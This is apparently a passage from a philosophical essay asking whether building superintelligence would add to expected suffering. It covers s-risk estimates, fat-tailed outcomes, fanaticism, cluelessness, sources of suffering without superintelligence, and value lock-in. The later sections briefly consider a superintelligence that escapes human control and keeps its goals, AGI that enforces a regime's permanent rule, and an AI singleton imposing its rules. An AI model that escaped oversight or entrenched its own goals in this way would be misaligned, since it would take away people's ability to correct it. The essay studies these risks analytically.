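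This comparison determines how far alignment can answer the argument for forgoing superintelligence. Let q be the probability that people stay in control, C the expected suffering that superintelligence adds to the baseline future if they do, and U the expected suffering that it adds if they don't. Then

dS = q × C + (1 − q) × U

Solving alignment would raise q towards 1, and dS would approach C. Suppose U is 100. If C is 10, raising q from one half to 1 reduces dS from 55 to 10. If C is 90, the same change reduces dS only from 95 to 90. If C is greater than U, solving alignment increases expected suffering.

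Alignment would probably also raise dH, because people would create more happiness than an AI that didn't care about it. That might satisfy someone with a modest exchange rate, even if dS hardly changed, but not someone who thinks no happiness can make up for torture. Someone with the second view would have to believe that people in control of superintelligence would prevent at least as much extreme suffering as they caused. Whether they would depends on who they are and what they want.

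## How likely the worst outcomes are, and whether small probabilities should decide

Near misses, threats, neglected digital minds and human cruelty each add to dS, the extra suffering expected from superintelligence, in proportion to their probability. Nobody can measure these probabilities from past cases, because no s-risk has ever come true as far as anyone knows, so every published estimate is a judgement.

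### Published estimates

There are very few estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are. Althaus and Gloor gave one in a 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Sotala and Gloor gave another in 2017, and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gave a third in *S-risks*, its profile of the problem. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* discusses a related survey of machine-learning researchers, and Michael Aird's database of existential-risk estimates includes a related guess by the economist Bryan Caplan.

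| Source | What it covers | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016 | Suffering in "cosmically significant amounts" | "Significant", no number | Many possible routes |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far | Comparable to extinction, no number | Possible mechanisms and historical parallels |
| 80,000 Hours, undated | Outcomes worse than human extinction | Very low, much lower than extinction | The organisation's guess |
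| AI Impacts, 2022 survey | "Extremely bad" long-run effects of advanced AI | Median 5% | Researchers' opinions |
| Caplan, 2008, in Aird's database | A totalitarian world government that arises within a thousand years and lasts at least a thousand | 5% | Personal guess |

Only the survey and Caplan's guess contain numbers, and neither is about s-risks. The median answers to the survey's separate questions about extinction-level disasters were 5% and 10%, so AI Impacts guesses that many people who chose "extremely bad" had extinction in mind. Caplan's figure is for a lasting world totalitarian government, which could cause astronomical suffering but wouldn't necessarily do so. It falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease and rises to 25% if only one country remains.

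Max Daniel argued in a 2017 talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. But agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it seems. Gloor is an author of two of the estimates in the table, and Aird warns that the estimates in the database are probably not very independent, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures. 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than fifty people in the world work explicitly on reducing s-risks, and gives this as a reason it is hard to know how likely s-risks are.

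### Whether s-risks are as likely as extinction

Sotala and Gloor seem to contradict 80,000 Hours partly because the two are discussing different outcomes. Sotala and Gloor's definition of astronomical suffering includes mostly happy futures in which a tiny share of minds are in agony, and anyone who expects the future to contain a very large number of minds should find such an outcome fairly likely. 80,000 Hours accepts that the future might contain vastly more suffering than the past, but it assigns a low probability to futures so bad that extinction would have been better.

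"Comparable to extinction" is also a loose standard. The estimates of existential catastrophe from AI in Aird's database range from 0.05% to 50%, so almost any probability of an s-risk would be comparable to at least one of them.

Sotala and Gloor describe ways things could go wrong but never assign them a probability. One of their arguments is the "Anna Karenina principle", which is that many things have to go right for a good result, while a single failure can spoil it. If a good future had ten independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, it would meet all ten only about 35% of the time. But a spoiled future might just be empty or dull, so the principle gives little reason to expect agony.

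Sotala and Gloor are more convincing when they answer Bostrom's early argument that a civilisation able to settle space could probably also make its members' lives worth living. They reply that people don't always use the abilities they have, and point out that about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of the world's food went to waste.

Althaus and Gloor argue more generally that even if each route to an s-risk is unlikely, only one has to happen. With ten independent routes that each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 9.6%, and psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate such combined chances. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* adds that the routes don't all depend on the same assumptions. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, people could still spread factory farming or oppressive governments to other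 planets.

Many of the worst routes, though, share the assumption that software can suffer. If either all ten routes happened or none did, their combined chance would be 1%, the same as for any one of them. There are also many ways for humanity to go extinct, so having many routes can't show that s-risks are as likely as extinction.

The claim is therefore plausible on Sotala and Gloor's broad definition of an s-risk, but they give little support for it if an s-risk has to be worse than extinction. Neither version is enough to decide whether to forgo superintelligence, because a probability alone doesn't determine dS.

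### Why a few extreme outcomes may hold most of the expected suffering

Suppose that the future has only two possible outcomes:

- A 99% chance of 1 unit of suffering contributes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 units.
- A 1% chance of 1,000 units of suffering contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units.

The unlikely outcome accounts for 91% of the expected suffering. If its actual probability were 0.1%, expected suffering would fall from about 11 units to about 2, so the total depends mainly on the probability that is hardest to estimate.

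In a 2020 essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Tobias Baumann gave three premises for prioritizing s-risks: the long-term future matters most, preventing severe suffering should come before other goals, and we should focus on worst cases. He examined the third premise more closely in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021). One test he suggests is whether the worst 1% of outcomes contain more than half of all expected suffering.

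He thinks it plausible to treat the amount of future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how much conflict there is and whose values prevail. Multiplying factors can concentrate most of the expected suffering in a few unlikely outcomes. Suppose there are five factors, and each is equally likely to triple the amount of suffering or cut it to a third. The chance that all five triple it is about 3%, but suffering would then be 243 times its starting level, and this one case accounts for 59% of the expected total.

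If the amount of suffering is the product of many factors, it approximately follows a lognormal distribution, and the parameter σ measures its spread. The worst 1% of outcomes account for about 9% of expected suffering if σ is 1, 37% if it is 2, and 75% if it is 3. Nobody knows what σ is for the future of civilisation.

Baumann looks at how concentrated other harms are. A few wars cause a very large share of war deaths, and natural disasters follow a similar pattern. It is less clear that the worst crimes cause most of the harm from crime. Among present sources of suffering, factory farming may not cause much more than industrial fishing or insect farming. He finds only moderate support for the idea that the worst cases account for most harm, and recommends spending a significant share of resources on them and the rest on other outcomes.

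Baumann also sets aside differences in total suffering that depend only on the size of the universe. The total may turn out to be enormous because the universe is much larger than people think, but this doesn't help anyone decide what to do. He prefers to compare the states civilisation might end up in and the suffering we should expect from each.

Even if extreme outcomes dominate, they may have many different causes. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* notes that the richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of the country's wealth in 2007, but they were about three million people who had made their money in many industries. Similarly, 135 words make up half of a well-known collection of American English, which is a tiny share of the vocabulary but still a lot of words to deal with one by one.

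This variety of routes helps the case for forgoing superintelligence, because doing so would block every route that requires it, including those nobody has thought of, while a safeguard against sign errors would block only one. The essay itself recommends other broad measures, such as research on priorities and building a movement of people who want to reduce suffering.

### Shulman's argument that a little benevolence is enough

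An advanced civilisation could produce far more happiness or suffering on purpose than by accident. Carl Shulman discussed this in a 2012 blog post, *Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?* According to the EA Forum page *Hedonium*, the post introduced the word "hedonium" for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Shulman called the equivalent for pain "dolorium".

Shulman's default assumption, based on symmetry, is that hedonium produces as much pleasure from each joule of energy as dolorium produces pain. He uses evolution to explain why human pain may seem stronger than human pleasure, since an animal loses more descendants by dying than it gains by mating once. Designers of new minds wouldn't have to copy this imbalance.

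Suppose a civilisation spends a share h of its energy on hedonium and a share s on dolorium. With an exchange rate of k, the happiness makes up for the suffering if

h × H > k × s × D

If H equals D and k is 1, the total is positive as long as h is larger than s. Far more people want happiness than suffering, so even a weak preference for happiness could be enough. Sotala and Gloor conclude that futures with more suffering than happiness may be unlikely, unless a singleton without compassion prevents anyone from making hedonium.

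This is a good argument for optimism if you are a classical utilitarian, but it is much less reassuring if you have a higher exchange rate. If a civilisation spent 2% of its energy on hedonium and 1% on dolorium, anyone with an exchange rate above 2 would think the suffering outweighed the happiness, and the 1% could be an s-risk on its own.

The assumption that H = D is also open to doubt. Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is, and compares asking whether H = D to asking whether it takes more energy to produce fear or pride. Even if H and D were equal, dolorium might be cheaper or easier to build. Equal efficiency wouldn't imply equal intensity, because the most efficient hedonium might consist of huge numbers of mild pleasures.

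In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding objects that Shulman's post doesn't justify the symmetry it assumes. Vinding also suggests that competition could make intense suffering useful to future minds, as it apparently was to animals. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver uses neuroscience to argue that pleasure and pain are not opposite ends of a single scale. The philosopher Travis Timmerman considers it largely an empirical question whether welfare can go as far below neutral as above it, and wouldn't be surprised if it couldn't. These arguments make it hard to be confident that D and H are equal, though they don't show that D is greater.

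Threats are a more direct problem, because they can lead to suffering that nobody wants for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor point out that someone might make dolorium to extort those who care about suffering. A more benevolent civilisation would devote more resources to hedonium, but it would also be a better target for extortion, so h and s could rise together. Baumann, however, thinks large-scale threats are very unlikely to materialise. The survey about creating hell also suggests that some people do want suffering.

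An indifferent AI might create both happiness and suffering by accident. Althaus and Gloor agree, but think accidental suffering is more likely because people value only a small part of what could exist. For example, many people wouldn't care much about a few seconds of intense happiness in a mind with no past or future. But a classical utilitarian would count those seconds in full, so this argument works only for people with more complicated values.

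### Fanaticism

Judging choices by their average outcome can give enormous weight to outcomes that almost certainly won't happen. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a tiny probability of a sufficiently good or bad outcome can override everything else. The usual example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you an infinite reward tomorrow if you hand over your money today. The stranger could equally threaten to torture 10^40 digital minds. If you thought there was one chance in 10^20 that the threat was real and that paying would prevent it, paying would save 10^20 minds on average, but giving in to every such stranger seems absurd.

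Someone who would forgo superintelligence because of a tiny chance of vast suffering may seem to be making the same mistake. That reasoning can also support building it. Suppose superintelligence has a 1% chance of creating 10^25 miserable minds and a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10^35 happy ones, with each life equally intense. On average, that makes 10^23 miserable minds and 10^26 happy ones. Only someone who thinks it takes more than 1,000 happy lives to make up for one miserable life would then want to forgo superintelligence, and they too would change their mind if the imagined number of happy minds were slightly larger.

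People who think no happiness can make up for torture would not risk torture for a tiny chance of paradise. But they still face the problem of fanaticism, where tiny chances of extreme outcomes decide what to do. There is also some tiny chance that only a superintelligence could prevent an even larger amount of torture, perhaps somewhere far from Earth.

The obvious solution is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but it is hard to say where the cutoff should be. According to *Non-Negligible*, any choice feels somewhat arbitrary, whether it is one in a million, a billion or a trillion. Whether a risk falls below the cutoff can also depend on how finely someone divides it into scenarios. A risk of one in a thousand might consist of a million scenarios with a probability of one in a billion each. A person who ignored everything below one in a million would ignore every scenario, and so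 the whole risk.

It makes more sense to apply the limit to s-risks as a whole, and *Non-Negligible* argues that their combined probability is too high to ignore. If it is around 1%, taking it seriously isn't fanatical, since people buy insurance against less likely disasters. But some arguments about s-risks depend on much smaller probabilities. In Tomasik's sign-flip calculation, teaching an AI to oppose suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is just above one in a million. Someone who relies on that calculation needs to explain why such small chances should count.

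Another response is to accept fanaticism, because avoiding it also has strange results. Suppose you are certain to spare one person a day of torture. You can double the number of people spared if you accept a 1% reduction in your chance of success, from 100% to 99%. This seems worth it, and so does doubling the number again for another 1% reduction, from 99% to 98.01%. After 2,000 such trades, your chance of sparing anyone is about one in 540 million. To avoid ending up there, you have to refuse a trade that offers twice the benefit for almost the same chance of success.

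Some philosophers reject plain averages for other reasons. Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* considers rules that let cautious people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. These rules can make a small chance of disaster count for more, so they don't prevent fanaticism about suffering.

### Unawareness and cluelessness

Even a rough calculation of expected suffering requires a list of possible outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that our lists are too incomplete for such calculations, because we have never thought of many of the possible consequences of our actions. We know others only as vague categories, such as "conflict between AIs", which could mean anything from a trade dispute to an eternity of torture.

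With ordinary uncertainty, such as about the roll of a die, we can list every possible outcome and calculate an average. We can't do this for consequences that nobody has imagined. We could put them in a category called "everything else", but we would have to choose a probability and a value for it, and a wide range of choices would be equally reasonable.

Suppose we estimate that, through the known routes, forgoing superintelligence would reduce expected suffering by 10 units. Suppose everything else could reasonably add anything from a reduction of 50 units to an increase of 50. The overall effect is then somewhere between a reduction of 60 and an increase of 40. If further research raised the first estimate from 10 to 15, we still couldn't say whether forgoing superintelligence would help or harm, a predicament philosophers call cluelessness.

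A common reply is that unknown effects cancel out, because they are as likely to be good as bad. Althaus and Gloor use similar reasoning to reject an estimate, which some prominent effective altruists gave them privately, that the future will contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. They think unknown possibilities should move such an extreme ratio towards an even balance. That is a sensible warning against overconfidence, but DiGiovanni would deny that it justifies treating the unknown effects as exactly balanced. If they were, the smallest known benefit would decide the matter, but in the example a known reduction of 10 units doesn't seem to be enough.

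Others reply that we have to choose anyway, so we should use our best guess. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't turn an arbitrary number into evidence. We can still choose for other reasons, such as our duties to people alive now, but we shouldn't claim that our choice reduces expected suffering across the whole future.

A better reply is that we can predict some things without listing every possibility. A chess player can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing what moves the grandmaster will make. Similarly, an AI that wants to prevent suffering will keep trying to do so in situations its makers never imagined, and a sadistic one will keep trying to cause it. So we may have good reason to prefer the first AI to the second. It is harder to predict the effects of forgoing superintelligence this way, because that decision doesn't determine what the people who inherit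 the future will want or be able to do.

Cluelessness isn't a reason to build superintelligence either, because if nobody can tell whether forgoing it would increase or reduce expected suffering, the effect of building it is just as uncertain.

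## Suffering that remains possible without superintelligence

Whether superintelligence adds suffering depends on how much there would be without it, and people who worry about s-risks have written much less about that. A future without superintelligence would still differ from today's world, because people could invent almost anything else over the following millions of years, including interstellar ships, computer emulations of human brains, and very capable AI systems that fall short of superintelligence.

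People who stay on Earth might also die out. Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* cites a traditional estimate of a one in a hundred million chance per year that an asteroid impact kills everyone. In Tremlett's 2025 symposium, the philosopher Will MacAskill assumed that life on Earth would last about another billion years. If both figures are right, people who stay will almost certainly go extinct before the planet becomes uninhabitable, unless they learn to deflect asteroids.

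Animals have existed for roughly 600 million years. If nobody ever intervenes, wild animals could suffer about as much over the rest of Earth's history as they have so far, or somewhat more. That would be terrible, but an s-risk has to involve vastly more suffering than all of the past. Suffering on that scale would probably require either life on other planets or enormous numbers of digital minds.

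| Source of suffering | Technology it needs | How large it could become | Would a ban on superintelligence slow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal farming | Today's | Tens of billions of land animals a year, and far more only in space | Not on Earth |
| Wild animals on terraformed planets | Ways to change a planet's climate and air | A few planets at first | Probably |
| Directed panspermia | Small probes carrying microbes | Thousands of planets or more, after billions of years | Hardly |
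| War between settlements | Settlement of other stars | The populations of many star systems | Yes, if it slows settlement |
| Lasting totalitarian rule | Surveillance and AI that can enforce orders | Everyone on Earth, for as long as it lasts | Only partly |
| Brain emulations | Detailed brain scans and fast computers | Trillions of minds on Earth, and far more in space | Probably |
| Sentient but less capable AIs | Unknown, perhaps close to today's | Similar to emulations | Not unless it covers them |

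### Farmed and wild animals

Farmers killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide. If the number kept growing at that rate, about 4% a year, it would reach 3.4 trillion a year after another century, which would take far more feed than Earth could plausibly produce. Farming could therefore become an s-risk only if people took it into space, and settlers who had to build every field themselves would have a good reason to leave livestock behind. A ban on superintelligence would not reduce farming on Earth, and might prolong it if superintelligence would have found a cheap way to make meat without animals.

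Settlers might also bring wild animals as part of terraforming. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Tomasik (2014) describes how people could thicken Mars's atmosphere and then introduce hardy microbes, plants and eventually animals. The early stages would be useful even without the later ones, because a denser atmosphere would shield settlers from cosmic rays. But a review that Tomasik cites considers animal life on Mars a distant prospect, and a comment on *Wild animal welfare in the far future* suggests that people will mostly build rotating space habitats instead, because terraforming is so much harder. If so, they might never spread many wild vertebrates.

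Directed panspermia, which means sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that life will evolve there, is much easier. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed in 1973 that life on Earth might have begun this way. They pointed out that a rocket travelling at 0.1% of the speed of light could cross 100,000 light years in 100 million years, and that bacteria would probably survive the journey better than mice. Sandberg and Soryl (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, think humans could soon attempt it and might succeed.

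Some people would like to seed other planets with life. Michael Mautner, for example, has proposed an ethics that aims to maximise the amount of life in the galaxy, measured in kilogram-years. But O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that a mission that led to sentient animals would probably do more harm than good, because natural selection makes widespread suffering predictable on any planet. On Earth, pairs of many species have thousands of young, and in a stable population only about two of them survive to breed. O'Brien adds that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, which nobody who sends out microbes could fulfil.

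If such missions produced animals on a thousand planets, each with a history like Earth's, they would cause a thousand times as much suffering as has occurred on Earth. This is the clearest s-risk that requires no AI, and a ban on superintelligence would hardly affect it. However, the suffering would take extremely long to arise. On Earth, animals appeared about three billion years after the first microbes, and many seeded planets might never produce any. Any civilisation that still existed by then would have had plenty of time to intervene.

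Tomasik thinks a civilisation advanced enough to spread microbes would probably also send out self-replicating spacecraft, so most life in space would be digital. Even then, people who loved nature might fill virtual worlds with animals realistic enough to suffer when eaten.

### War between settlements

Phil Torres argued in 2018 that settling space would probably lead to catastrophic wars. John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains the argument. It starts from Hobbes's claim that people without a common authority fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation. Torres thinks settlements in space could never have such an authority because they would be too far apart to govern together, and their inhabitants would evolve into different species that might not understand one another. Their weapons could also be so powerful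 that deterrence would fail. Torres concludes that people should delay settling space for as long as possible.

Danaher thinks isolation would make war less likely, because settlements that rarely communicate and don't share resources have little to fight about. Ćirković objects that Torres treats very different distances alike. A message takes minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which is comparable to delays ancient empires coped with. Only much larger distances would make government impossible. Torres also imagines weapons that destroy whole galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and the energy released by completely converting the mass of more than 3,000 suns.

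Ćirković also expects digital or redesigned descendants to leave human aggression behind. That is less convincing, because Fearon's explanations for war don't depend on aggressive instincts, and two calm civilisations could still hide their strength or break their promises.

Even if Torres is right about war, it is unclear how much suffering would result. A weapon that kills everyone on a planet also ends their suffering. In one of Torres's scenarios, a settlement tries to kill every sentient being in order to end suffering. War between settlements is an s-risk mainly if it lasts a very long time or if the sides threaten to torture people.

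### Lasting totalitarian rule

Totalitarian governments have so far been unable to prevent their leaders from dying or their leaders' successors from changing course. MacAskill thinks AI could remove these limits. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could, for example, enforce a regime's rules and perhaps keep its rulers alive indefinitely. This could lead to lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become practically impossible to change for a very long time. In the symposium, MacAskill considered lock-in quite a bit more likely than human extinction this century, while another philosopher, Andreas Mogensen, guessed that extinction was at least as likely.

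AGI usually means AI that can do roughly what humans can, which is much less than superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence that allowed AGI would leave this route open. The ban might also require powerful worldwide enforcement, and Caplan thought lasting totalitarianism would be much more likely if only one country remained. Ćirković similarly objects that Torres's argument would justify repressive control of humanity on Earth.

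A regime confined to Earth could still cause a vast amount of suffering if it lasted. A constant population of ten billion, with each person living for 80 years, would add up to 125 trillion lives over a million years, more than a thousand times the number of humans ever born. But few governments have lasted even a thousand years, and to cause suffering on that scale, a regime would also have to keep most of its subjects miserable the whole time.

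### Brain emulations and less capable AIs

Digital minds don't require superintelligence. People could emulate brains, and simpler AI systems might become sentient without anyone intending it. If unhappy emulations were more productive than happy ones, competition could still fill the workforce with them.

People could also create digital minds to hurt them. Sotala and Gloor point out that Roman crowds watched gladiators die for entertainment, and that players of today's computer games routinely kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If a billion people each played a game with a thousand sentient characters, there would be a trillion potential victims. Future governments might also keep criminals alive indefinitely to continue punishing them.

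Energy limits how many digital minds Earth could hold. Humanity now uses about 18 trillion watts, and a human brain uses about 20 watts. If digital minds were equally efficient, today's energy supply could run 900 billion of them. A hundred times as much energy could run 90 trillion, but the waste heat alone would warm the planet by around one degree. The estimate of 10^25 minds around a single star is about a hundred billion times larger still. Running 10^25 minds would require collecting much of a star's energy in space.

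A ban on superintelligence would probably delay emulations, because a superintelligence could do the necessary neuroscience much faster than people. But it is unclear whether the ban would cover them. Millions of copies of a brilliant scientist, each thinking a thousand times faster than the original, might together amount to a superintelligence. A permanent ban would have to limit how fast emulations could run and how closely they could work together.

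Less capable AIs would be harder still to exclude. A ban on superintelligence might increase their number, since a company that couldn't use one superintelligent system might run a million weaker ones instead. If those could suffer, the ban would have made this problem worse.

### Superintelligence as a cure

Many of these dangers persist because nobody has the power to stop them. Sotala and Gloor borrow an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which nearly everyone would gain if all countries halved their armies and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first. They also cite the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that human morality evolved to help people cooperate within their own group and fight outsiders, so it works poorly for problems that require worldwide compromise.

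Sotala and Gloor find another reason in psychology to worry about development that nobody guides. On average, people never fully recover their well-being after disability or divorce, while the happiness they gain from marriage or a new job fades almost completely. Random changes might therefore do lasting harm more easily than lasting good. However, a study of people living in slums found them more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. But satisfaction and suffering are different things, and Sotala and Gloor leave the question open.

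A superintelligence that became a singleton could enforce rules that people can't agree on. It could forbid employers to use suffering workers, stop sadists from building their own hells, and prevent anyone from seeding planets with microbes. Sotala and Gloor accept that a world government, or a civilisation whose members all came to share the same values, could also become a singleton, but they don't expect either soon. If people spread to distant stars first, they may be too far apart to agree on anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as a reason why early settlement could make s-risks harder to prevent.

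The cure would work only under demanding conditions:

- The superintelligence has to gain lasting control without a conflict that causes more suffering than it later prevents.
- It has to care about suffering in animals and digital minds as well as in people.
- It has to recognise suffering in unfamiliar minds.
- It has to keep these values as it changes itself and spreads through space.
- It has to pursue its other goals without creating large numbers of suffering workers or simulations.

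An AI that met most of these conditions could still do great harm. For instance, if it controlled everything but didn't recognise suffering in simple digital minds, nobody could correct the mistake.

A superintelligence also can't prevent more suffering than would occur without it. If people would otherwise have stayed on Earth, even a superintelligence that ended all suffering there would prevent far less than a badly designed one could cause across a galaxy.

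### How much depends on space settlement

People who expect relatively little suffering without superintelligence usually rely on this difference in scale. Althaus and Gloor warn in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that a future with space settlement would multiply total suffering by a huge factor if it went wrong. AI makes space settlement easier because people can copy software far faster than they can train workers, and machines don't need air or food. Most goals also require resources, so a superintelligence with almost any aim would have a reason to settle space. Without superintelligence, settlement might come much later or never.

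Without superintelligence, the risk of astronomical suffering would depend much more on whether people ever settled the galaxy than on when. If they settled it ten thousand years later than a superintelligence would have, they would still have billions of years in which to cause suffering there.

Let a be the probability of large-scale space settlement without superintelligence, and b the probability with it. Let X be the expected suffering in a settled future without superintelligence, and Y the expected suffering in a settled future with it. If the suffering in unsettled futures is small enough to ignore, then

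dS = b × Y − a × X

and superintelligence adds suffering whenever Y / X is greater than a / b. Suppose superintelligence raises the chance of settlement from 30% to 90%. It would then have to make settled futures contain less than a third as much suffering in order to reduce suffering overall. If the chance without superintelligence were only 1%, it would have to eliminate almost 99% of the suffering. If it were 80%, eliminating a little over 11% would be enough.

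There are good reasons to think *a* is low. People are fragile, other stars are very far away, and there is little public demand for going. Ćirković cites an estimate that obesity costs the United States about twelve times as much as its space programmes each year. But people who forgo superintelligence forever would have hundreds of millions of years to change their minds, as long as they survived. Less capable AI could also run self-replicating probes, which might need reliability more than intelligence. Anyone who expects civilisation to last a very long time should therefore be reluctant to set *a* close to zero.

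### The dispute in the 2025 symposium

In the symposium, Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, argued for giving priority to the welfare of our descendants, who could be astronomically numerous if humanity survives. A supporter of a moratorium on superintelligence replied that a moratorium would serve this aim too, because it would reduce the s-risks from superintelligence and give people time to deal with those they might cause themselves, such as by taking factory farming into space.

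The opposing reply cited Vinding, who considers it about equally urgent to prevent horrific outcomes under human control and under AI control. The supporter answered that Vinding hadn't justified this view. They argued that superintelligence would be much more powerful than humanity, so the suffering it caused would probably be on a much larger scale and was far more urgent to prevent.

The supporter has a point, because the only number Vinding offers is Tomasik's 52% credence that human control would result in less suffering. That is a quick guess, and it doesn't measure how much suffering there would be in either case. But Vinding's human-controlled futures include those in which people control a superintelligence and have its power, whereas the supporter is considering a moratorium, under which nobody has that power. On the supporter's comparison, the asymmetry is plausible for the next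 few centuries. It is weaker over millions of years, when people without superintelligence might settle other stars and run trillions of emulations. A superintelligence's greater power would also let it prevent more suffering, so its power alone isn't enough to show that dS is positive.

### Evidence that would change the answer

The premise that superintelligence adds suffering is most plausible if people would otherwise stay near Earth and if nobody can make a superintelligence reliably care about all sentient beings. The premise would be weaker if ordinary AI learned to run factories that built copies of themselves from asteroids, because space settlement without superintelligence would then look much more likely. It would also be weaker if AI systems consistently protected animals and other AIs even when their operators didn't ask them to. Signs that people were losing interest in space,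 or that AI systems stopped caring about others as they became more capable, would strengthen it.

Learning whether software can suffer might change the answer most. If it can't, superintelligence couldn't cause suffering by mistreating digital workers, simulated people or emulations. The dangers to biological beings would remain, including directed panspermia. But people could carry that out without superintelligence, and a well-motivated superintelligence could stop it. It would then be much easier to believe that superintelligence would reduce suffering overall.

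## What irreversibility adds to the case for waiting

People can usually correct a bad decision because those who made it eventually die, lose power or change their minds. Superintelligence might remove these sources of change, so whatever it first brought about would last. That is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't settle whether people should wait before building superintelligence or never build it.

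### How an outcome could become permanent

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how lock-in could work, and MacAskill summarises it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, and make every police and military machine obey the AGI. It could also store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack would destroy them all.

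Human institutions drift because each generation of officials reads the rules a little differently, but computers can copy software without error. If the AGIs that enforced the constitution changed as they learned, the regime could reload the original version and have it check whether their goals were still the same.

AI enforcers would never get tired or join a revolt. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that regimes struggle to keep their human supporters loyal and would find it much easier to keep AIs loyal. A regime might also be able to choose the values of the next generation. MacAskill thinks such a dictatorship might not need surveillance, because its citizens would have been designed to approve of it.

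A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals to overthrow it. Several rival powers could also each last indefinitely if territory were much easier to defend than to attack, as star systems might be. MacAskill thinks a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Later probes would be unlikely to catch them, and a recall signal would work only if the first probes were designed to obey it.

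A superintelligence that escaped human control could preserve its own goals in the same way. The AI in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds example could keep making the same faulty minds forever. Threats that nobody could withdraw might outlast the disputes that led to them. People might also have good lives while other beings suffered. A comment on *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of lock-in risks, describes a scenario in which other sentient beings are tortured for people's mild convenience until the universe ends.

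Lock-in might happen without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and those systems influence institutions. Values in the model can converge on a consensus that is worse for most or all groups, and the feedback makes that consensus harder to escape. We can't infer from the model how likely this is in practice.

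### Reasons to doubt that lock-in would last

No regime has ever made itself permanent, but MacAskill argues that a future one could, because advanced technology could end the causes of past upheavals, including new inventions, foreign attacks and the deaths of rulers. A long period of change can still end in a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

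A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. To last forever, the regime would need its chance of collapse to keep falling from one period to the next. If that chance stayed at 10%, the regime would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, but it would almost certainly collapse eventually. If the chance started at 10% and halved each period, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

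A regime enforced by AGI might not last. A government that couldn't reliably align an AGI couldn't trust one to enforce its constitution, and a misaligned AI that seized power would have to solve the same problem for its successors. Two perfect copies of an AGI that had since learned different things might disagree about how old goals apply to new situations, such as whether a new kind of digital mind counts as a citizen. The regime might also meet alien rivals. MacAskill estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth does.

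MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the long-run future could be by about a third, which would leave most of it unresolved.

These doubts are only partly reassuring about s-risks, because an outcome doesn't have to last forever to be astronomically bad. If a regime tormented 10^22 digital minds for a year and then collapsed, it would still have caused far more suffering than all of human history contains.

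### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied irreversible decisions since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Claude Henry considered choices such as whether to develop wild land. If you leave a forest standing, you can still clear it later, but you can't get it back if you clear it and then discover that it was valuable. Option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, is the expected benefit of keeping the choice open until you know more.

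Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, including Fisher, ignored the benefit of waiting by replacing uncertain future values with their averages. The argument doesn't require risk aversion, because someone who cares only about expected value still has a reason to wait if waiting might lead to a better choice.

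Suppose building superintelligence has a 90% chance of being worth +100 and a 10% chance of being worth −800. Ignoring any cost of delay, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 | 10 |
| Never build | No gain or loss | 0 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and build only in the good case | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| Wait, but learning catches only half of the bad cases | 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 800 | 50 |
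| Wait, but later decision-makers ignore suffering and build anyway | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 | 10 |

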